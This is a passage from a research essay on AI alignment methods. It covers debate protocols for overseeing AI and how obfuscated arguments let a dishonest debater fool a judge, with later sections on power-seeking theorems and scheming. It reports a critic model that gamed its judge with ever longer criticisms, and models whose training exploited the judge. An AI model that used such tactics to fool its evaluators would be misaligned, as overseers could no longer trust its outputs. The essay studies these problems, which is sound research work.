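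Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, describing their complexity results as "analogies only". They ran one small experiment where a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a digit named in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9 percent, or to 74.4 percent if the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance. The debaters ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, so the experiment came fairly close to the theorem's assumption of very powerful players. The dishonest debater had no chance to build a long argument.

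### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters at first did well by being evasive or by changing what they meant partway through. The researchers responded with stricter rules, including cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, without access to what was said afterwards. In theory, cross-examination extends debate to a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

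The researchers then found a tactic that they could not stop. A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Their example from formal logic shows how. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *A* that neither debater can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false, then makes two claims:

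- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these claims imply *F*, which Bob knows is false, so one of them must be wrong. The error is in the first claim if *A* is false and in the second if *A* is true, but Bob can only guess which to attack. Alice can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way, using another uncertain statement. This leaves one false claim among four after the second round of splitting, and one among 1,024 after the tenth.

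A judge who checks a few steps of this argument will almost certainly find no error, but will also find none in a few steps of a long honest argument, where a dishonest opponent can insist that one exists. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct dishonest arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied. They gave examples but did not measure how often the tactic won. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was suspicious. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, and is therefore hard to justify to a judge step by step.

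The proposal assumed that the honest debater can always find the faulty step, and this assumption failed. Bob may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the step that is wrong. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. If Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no actual factor, Bob has to find a factor to show which claim is false.

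Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have only polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for a much smaller class of problems, called MA. Roughly, these are problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check quickly, with the help of random sampling. They considered this a serious loss, because experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check.

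### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that an honest debater with polynomial time be able to beat a dishonest one with unlimited time. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only slightly more time than the calculation takes, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the calculation is.

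Obfuscation fails here because Alice writes out the whole argument and Bob has time to check all of it. But the protocol works only if there is a complete argument that people could check and Alice has time to write. This is essentially the limit that Barnes and Christiano identified. The improvement is that a person now has to check only one step instead of all of them.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol treats each human judgement as a probability. Alice estimates how likely people are to say yes at each step. If Bob disputes an estimate, the judge asks many people about that step and compares their answers with Alice's estimate. This version assumes that small errors in the judgements cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion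 must shift by less than *K* × δ, for a fixed *K*.

Some ordinary arguments violate this condition badly. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out yes. If the chance of a yes falls from 100 to 99.9 percent at each step, the chance of reaching the conclusion falls to about 37 percent. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with *K*², so for such an argument, checking every step would take fewer judgements. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because its constants were chosen for the proof and not for practical use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized the main theorem for this version in Lean, with different constants.

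### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed to avoid writing out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

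Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low. If a person then finds the subclaim true, Alice earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so hiding the error gains her nothing.

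A dishonest Bob could use the same estimates against a correct argument by denying the conclusion while doubting each subclaim only slightly. The protocol prevents this by making the rewards larger in later rounds and by requiring honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if getting each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε means getting the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

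If two thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion depends on the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each supporting study has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, the errors could be arranged so that the majority always flips, so ρ is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims all to be true, ρ is 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for a debate with *d* rounds of splitting:

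- **An honest prover can win.** If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever the estimator does.
- **A dishonest prover does worse.** For any strategy she uses, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps her average reward to at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

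Only the guarantee for an honest prover requires stability. If a correct argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it, but a prover still can't gain on average from a false one. This is a problem in subjects such as mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested leaving mathematical steps to a proof checker like Lean and using debate for the rest.

"Comparable computing power" also needs qualifying, because the computation the estimator needs grows by a factor of eight for each additional subclaim in a round, or about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists by constructing one from the true answers, so training would have to find one some other way.

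An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected the definition and are now among the paper's authors.

Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen then simplified the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but most of the 99 do not. She must then have misrepresented at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random exposes her about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single misrepresented paper could be enough to remove her majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

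With three layers of such claims, one debate catches a lie about one time in 64, and 300 debates catch it about 99 percent of the time. Checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims (99³). The guarantee now holds for each question separately instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for verdicts without assuming anything about how people reach them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols with only one prover.

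### Debates between language models

Experiments have mostly tested the simpler question of whether hearing an opponent helps a weak judge. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer. Debate has tended to help when the debaters can see a text hidden from the judge, and to help less when the judge can see everything.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, it made no measurable difference. The critic helped only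 when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of summarizing them. Letting the two sides answer each other had no measurable benefit, although in the original theorem the chain of replies is what lets the judge decide problems in PSPACE.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't tell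 when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They expect the critic to end up fooling the judge in debate training without a restriction like this.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested models as well as people, with 507 people taking part across five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy produced no improvement. This is encouraging, but guessing would give 50 percent. When groups of people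 combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Results for model judges were mixed: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

These results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote at most 150 words, and Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of 100 words, which leaves little room to hide one error among a thousand steps. The experiments did show a problem with the theorem's other simplifying assumption, that the judge never makes a mistake.

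### Whether the theorem helped to find the flaw

The assumption that failed was explicit in the early mathematics, whereas an informal proposal would probably have left it unstated. Irving and colleagues listed unlimited debaters and error-free judges among the assumptions that better models should change, and Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general problem years before the trials.

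But the theorem made it easy to underestimate how much depended on its assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The informal claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the assumption settles most of that question in advance. Cross-examination, the next theoretical advance, enlarged the class of problems that debate could solve but kept the same assumption. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have unlimited power, but they had hoped that clever ones could manage without it, a hope they later called "overly optimistic". Debates between people about physics, rather than the theory, showed that a dishonest debater could almost at will make honest-looking arguments that an honest debater without such power could not refute.

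The mathematics was much more useful once the flaw was known. Researchers could use it to see how much the flaw weakened debate and to define precisely what a repair had to achieve. But the main idea had already been stated in prose. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano wrote that a large argument could be trusted only if random checking would expose its flaws, for example because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Li and colleagues' protocol makes this condition exact, and their lower bound shows that it is unavoidable without further assumptions about human judgement. It is still unknown whether the arguments behind important decisions meet the condition, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many do not.

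## Did arguing in words before the mathematics help or mislead?

The first paper on debate stated the assumption that later failed, but only trials with people showed how much depended on it. Researchers disagree about what to learn from cases like this. Some think alignment ideas need to be clarified further in words before anyone defines them exactly, while others think only the right definition stays reliable in a powerful machine. A few, including Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, have concluded that loose words and idealized mathematics both misled the field.

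### Untangling concepts first

MIRI's argument for starting with words relies on what it calls deconfusion. Its *2018 update* (2018), published under Nate Soares's name, defines this as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. At twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that mathematicians had worked out.

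Soares also cites Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena through an intuition that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's work in three lines of mathematics. Soares adds that the field began to advance quickly only after this formalization, because researchers could then pass the ideas on accurately. His history supports starting with words and formalizing the ideas soon afterward.

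Soares thought alignment was still at the Faraday stage. For example, nobody needs to worry that the chess program Deep Blue will take over the world, because it considers only a chessboard. A more dangerous system would reason about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. It seems to include a hunter-gatherer's confused thoughts about a forest full of spirits, but not Deep Blue's analysis of a chessboard. *Embedded Agency* belongs to the same tradition. Its abstract describes an "informal survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning" for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

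Outsiders cannot easily tell whether deconfusion has succeeded. Soares conceded in an update that people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. In the same update, he explained MIRI's decision to keep new research private by default, which prevented outsiders from checking it.

Max Harms also thought it more important to find a simple, natural idea of corrigibility that people could point to than to measure it precisely. He warned that explicit metrics tend to keep people from noticing better concepts nearby. But he also thought vagueness was dangerous, because someone with only a fuzzy idea of a corrigible machine can picture a helpful human servant and overlook the problems.

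He therefore tightened his English definition before writing any mathematics. In the new version, the agent empowers its principal to "freely" fix its flaws. He added "freely" to exclude an agent that secretly controls the principal. He then explained in words what he meant by power, flaws, foresight and freedom, and admitted that a large gap remained between these explanations and a formal measure. His formula still contained the sign error, but the verbal account gave him a standard for recognizing it, since an agent that ruins the world plainly does not empower anyone.

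### Definitions that hold under pressure

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the case for mathematics. He imagines engineers who want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. They design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with its internal signals, but an adversary still recovers information from more complicated statistical patterns.

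For example, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and the device leaks its square. The correlation is zero, because a leak of 1 is as likely to come from −1 as from 1. But an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the internal signal was also 0. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and here it is about 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. If the engineers reduce the mutual information to zero, the leak reveals nothing about the signal, however clever the eavesdropper is.

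Wentworth calls a definition this robust the "True Name" of a concept. He wants True Names for goals, optimization and perhaps human values, because a powerful machine would put as much pressure on a faulty definition as the adversary does. A definition passes his test if both proof and experiment show that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect.

Zero correlation is also an exact mathematical definition, so exactness alone does not produce a true name. The engineers could have proved that their device met its specification, but they needed to remember what they meant by a leak to discover that they had specified the wrong thing. Wentworth's test depends on a prior understanding of the concept, which usually exists only in words and examples.

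Writing a definition down formally makes some mistakes easier to see. Taylor et al. (2016) observed that naive attempts to formalize the goals of an aligned system usually yield functions that, on inspection, encourage unintended behaviour. For example, Amodei and colleagues' first penalty for side effects would have made a robot resist other people's changes as well as avoid making its own.

Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without a true name. Competition and reputation led manufacturers to produce good nails long before anyone had a robust mathematical theory of markets. The one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key used only once, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But he argues that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results, and that with a powerful AI they might not notice the mistake until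 it is too late.

Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) offers computation as a model of success. Once theorists had a definition that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without checking their work against reality. But Altair doubts that Archimedes could have worked out computability theory, even though in principle it requires only thought. One critic of such research replied online that a theorist who can't imagine a relevant experiment has no way to discover that the theory doesn't fit the problem.

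### Wishful names

The complaint that words mislead AI researchers is older than alignment research. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked programmers who named parts of their programs "understand" or "goal" after what they hoped the code would do. He suggested renaming the main loop of an "understanding" program G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. He also suggested names that describe the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

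McDermott called the hopeful names "wishful mnemonics". Paine's (2009) blog post about the memo, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes its criticism of researchers who identify the shortcomings of a program's first version and then act as though the second already exists, which discourages anyone else from writing it. McDermott expected people in other fields to have equally bad faults.

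*wishful mnemonics* (2023), an online note, connects the memo with a warning by Philip Agre. He warned that researchers who invent a method along with a new way of talking usually need older methods to apply it, and that these older methods can pull the new one back towards the traditional approach. Something similar happened to corrigibility. A button press was easy to represent with utility functions, and "cooperates with correction" became a set of conditions on a button.

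In early 2024, Turner applied McDermott's criticism to alignment. His list of suspect terms included "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and especially "reward". He argued that in the most useful modern methods, the reward is a number that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. Whether the trained network will try to obtain high reward is a separate question, but the word "reward" suggests that it will.

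Turner developed this criticism in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He blamed the confusion for Nick Bostrom's prediction that reinforcement learning would tend to produce systems that seize control of their own reward signals. The strongest counterargument he knew was that human brains also learn by reinforcement, and people often care about something close to their reward.

The word "power" raises the same problem. Thorstad points out that its definition in the power-seeking theorems matches none of the three notions of human disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. If Turner had called the quantity "average attainable value", or given it an arbitrary label such as G0034, readers would have needed a further argument before concluding that agents that seek it threaten people.

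Several researchers replied that they could use loaded terms without being fooled. One said that by "expectation" he meant a weighted average over a probability distribution, and that nobody should assume he was imagining an inner consciousness. He wanted people to criticize bad arguments instead of policing language. If a term has led to a mistake, the critic should be able to expose it by substituting a neutral phrase.

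Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, tested an argument by Ajeya Cotra that Turner had criticized. He replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and thought the argument still held. Turner agreed that this was a useful test, but thought that without the word "reward" it was harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals.

Another reader preferred to ask for an example. Someone who says that unbounded optimization leads to world takeover might describe an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and so uses every resource to make them. A sceptic can then ask why anyone should expect an AI to want that. A third reader warned that long technical substitutes can create a false sense of understanding, because nobody yet knows whether a utility function is the right way to describe a mind.

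Another reply was that newcomers fall for suggestive words much more often than senior researchers do. Turner's experience suggests that this is not a complete defence. He had thought about reward functions throughout a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, yet he says the idea of reinforcement learners as reward maximizers led him to spend thousands of misdirected hours proving power-seeking theorems.

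### Ngo, Turner and the spherical cow

Even precise mathematics can mislead, because the model may describe a different phenomenon from the one under discussion. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raised this objection in an online exchange with Turner about the power-seeking theorems. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. In his view, an intelligent planner with no goals, trained on a random reward function, will probably come to seek things like survival and resources, whereas a neural network that starts from random settings will probably get stuck early and never form the concept of a goal.

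Turner agreed that the path of training mattered, and said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo thought it was misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. He argued that the best possible arrangement of human neurons for reproduction would probably give babies enormous knowledge at birth, but that we can learn nothing from this about how people behave.

Turner answered that researchers often use learning algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. Optimal behaviour is also easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour, so it is a natural place to start. Ngo said that almost none of the important proofs apply to the neural networks people use in practice. He added that he did not need to know the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft to be confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

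Turner compared his approach to the physicist's joke about a spherical cow. He argued that you learn more by starting with a sphere and asking which differences from a real cow matter than by refusing to simplify. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite weight, so Turner's model predicted that it would collapse spacetime and swallow the hill, not roll down it as Turner thought. Ngo said that an optimal policy is a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. He gave behaviourism as an example of an abstraction that left the people who studied it understanding less than before.

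Turner then narrowed his claim. He argued that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but we can predict some things it will not do, just as he could predict that Garry Kasparov would not let him win at chess in two moves. If people can see that an agent would achieve most goals better by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too.

Ngo ended his part with two doubts. The first was that agents act on the goals they have learned, which may be very different from the reward functions used to train them. The second was that neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan for distant outcomes, in which case they could earn high reward without seeking power. Turner agreed that the kinds of goals agents learn are important, but remained "highly skeptical" that his idealized theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

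He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him "was a serious error and made my work way less impactful". He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that plan with an internal utility function, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

### Turner's verdict on his own theorems

Turner had always listed optimal policies among his assumptions, but he treated optimality as a simplification that later work could relax. Listing it therefore did not answer Ngo's objection that assuming optimality changed the question being studied.

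In May 2023, Turner attached a warning to his online explanation of the result about rearranged reward functions. He called the explanation "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they already understood that trained systems do not necessarily aim at reward. He also added disclaimers to the 2019 paper, though he was still proud of it and thought it well written within its scope.

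He had more hope for the sequel, in which he and Tadepalli replaced optimality with retargetability. When he announced it, he said it could plausibly apply to realistic agents and was informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds exist. Even then, he feared that sharing it would strengthen mistaken ideas about utility maximization. By 2024 he was calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and citing both papers as credentials.

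The sequel gives some support to starting with an idealized model, since Turner reached the more general theorem by first studying optimal agents. But it does not answer Ngo's question of which goals training produces.

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* uses a comparison by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to show how badly counting can fail. They were criticizing the argument that training will probably produce scheming AIs, which only pretend to be aligned, because so many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme. By the same reasoning, a neural network would almost certainly fail to learn addition. Suppose a network trains on 80 of the 100 ways to add two single digits and can answer each of the other 20 with any whole number from 0 to 18. Only one of the roughly 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> possible sets of answers is entirely correct, yet networks trained on a similar task with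 four-digit numbers do learn to solve new problems.

Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments about scheming, replied that his arguments counted the settings of a network's parameters rather than the functions it might compute. Settings are the better thing to count, because many of them can produce the same function. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them.

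Turner's essay excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. Developers now train leading models to work as agents, so his reassurance applies to fewer systems than it did in 2024. When a reader asked about very long training on the outcomes of rich tasks, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, but he was not convinced that it would lead to disaster by default.

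### How the flaws came to light

The table compares eight ideas from the earlier sections. Each time runs from an early statement or formal version of the idea to a published account of the flaw. For power-seeking, the time ends with Turner's warning.

| Idea | What the words got right | What went wrong | How researchers found it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown | The agent neglects its button and manages the news | Proofs and thought experiments | 5 years (2010–2015) |
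| Harms's corrigibility | People should stay able to fix the agent | The formula rewards ruin | Toy problem | 1 year (2024–2025) |
| Deference from uncertainty | An unsure machine has a reason to listen | A bad prior removes the protection | Thought experiment, then a small model | Known in 2015, a year before the theorem |
| Learning values from behaviour | Nobody can write down everything people value | Behaviour does not separate values from mistakes | Proof | 17 years (2000–2017) |
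| Attainable utility preservation | One general penalty can cover harms nobody listed | A second robot escapes the penalty | Thought experiment on a grid | 1 year (2019–2020) |
| Power-seeking | Power helps with many goals | Counting goals says little about trained systems | Argument in words | 4 years (2019–2023) |
| Goodhart's law | Optimizing a proxy can backfire | The slogan omits when it backfires | Proofs, simulations and trained models | 46 years (1975–2021) |
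| Debate | An opponent can raise what a judge overlooks | An honest debater may be unable to find the flaw | Trials with people | 2 years (2018–2020) |

Proofs worked best on questions that a mathematical model could settle by itself. Conversation alone would not have shown that every reward function is compatible with a person's complete behaviour. What Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage was also discovered only through an attempted proof.

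Verbal arguments were most useful for checking whether a model fit what it was supposed to represent. Soares and colleagues used the example of a satisfaction-maximizer to show the main weakness of deference before the off-switch theorem existed. Ngo's objection to optimal policies also needed no mathematics.

The early verbal work therefore helped most by supplying test cases. It misled people when a familiar word came to name a narrower formal quantity but kept its old associations. "Power" is the clearest example. The sources do not support a simple rule about whether words or mathematics should come first. Harms wrote down a bad formula after spending a long time on the concept, and the debate researchers still needed people to argue about physics even though they had a theorem from the start.

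This comparison is weak evidence about research methods in general. It covers only eight cases, all well known, partly because their flaws were interesting. It leaves out any idea that someone formalized, saw fail within an hour and threw away, though mathematics worked very well in such cases. It also leaves out ideas rejected in conversation and whatever MIRI kept private. No one has developed the same idea both ways to compare the results.

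The times are also rough, because they depend on which publication counts as the start and on how many people were looking for problems. Harms's error lasted a year in a formula that few people had examined, while the ambiguity in value learning lasted 17 years in a field whose researchers mostly had other aims.

### When proofs become cheap

AI systems can now prove hard theorems. If one can prove or refute a precise claim in hours, the slow part is deciding which claim to give it. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) cites several studies that found that the quality of the formalization is often the main factor in how well AI systems prove theorems. It then raises the question of which statements deserve formalizing.

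Proof checkers do not solve this problem. *AIProver* (2026), which translates mathematical research into Lean, explains that Lean can confirm that the code is valid and the proof has no gaps, but not that the formal theorem matches the original, without extra assumptions or missing conditions. No general procedure can decide whether they match, so the system needs a judge for that step.

*Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for the error in which an AI-written formalization passes the checker but does not mean what the mathematician meant. It presents a tool that starts from a chosen theorem and sets aside everything that matters only to the proof, leaving people to review the definitions that could change what the theorem means. The tests included projects in physics and cryptography as well as pure mathematics.

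Alignment theory would need this kind of review even more, because its central terms have no settled definitions. In the two-value example, a researcher might use a prover to confirm that Harms's formula scores an obedient agent higher than one that ignores the person. The proof would succeed, since 0.5 is more than 0, but it would not reveal the sign error. If the researcher instead checked whether obedience earns the highest possible score, the prover could quickly return the ruinous agent as a counterexample.

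Lean would still accept a proof if someone renamed "corrigible" to G0034 throughout. A reviewer could do that, then ask whether the definition describes anything people would want to call corrigible.

When proofs take little effort, the mathematical half of Wentworth's test should be much easier. A researcher could check dozens of definitions against a list of desiderata and discard most of them in a day. The other half still requires evidence about real systems. A prover would have confirmed Turner's theorems but would not have shown that trained networks are poor examples of optimal policies.

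It is unclear how much alignment theorists used AI provers in 2026. At least one result in the field, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate theorem, has been machine-checked, but only studies of people's arguments can show how often its assumption about small errors in judgement holds.
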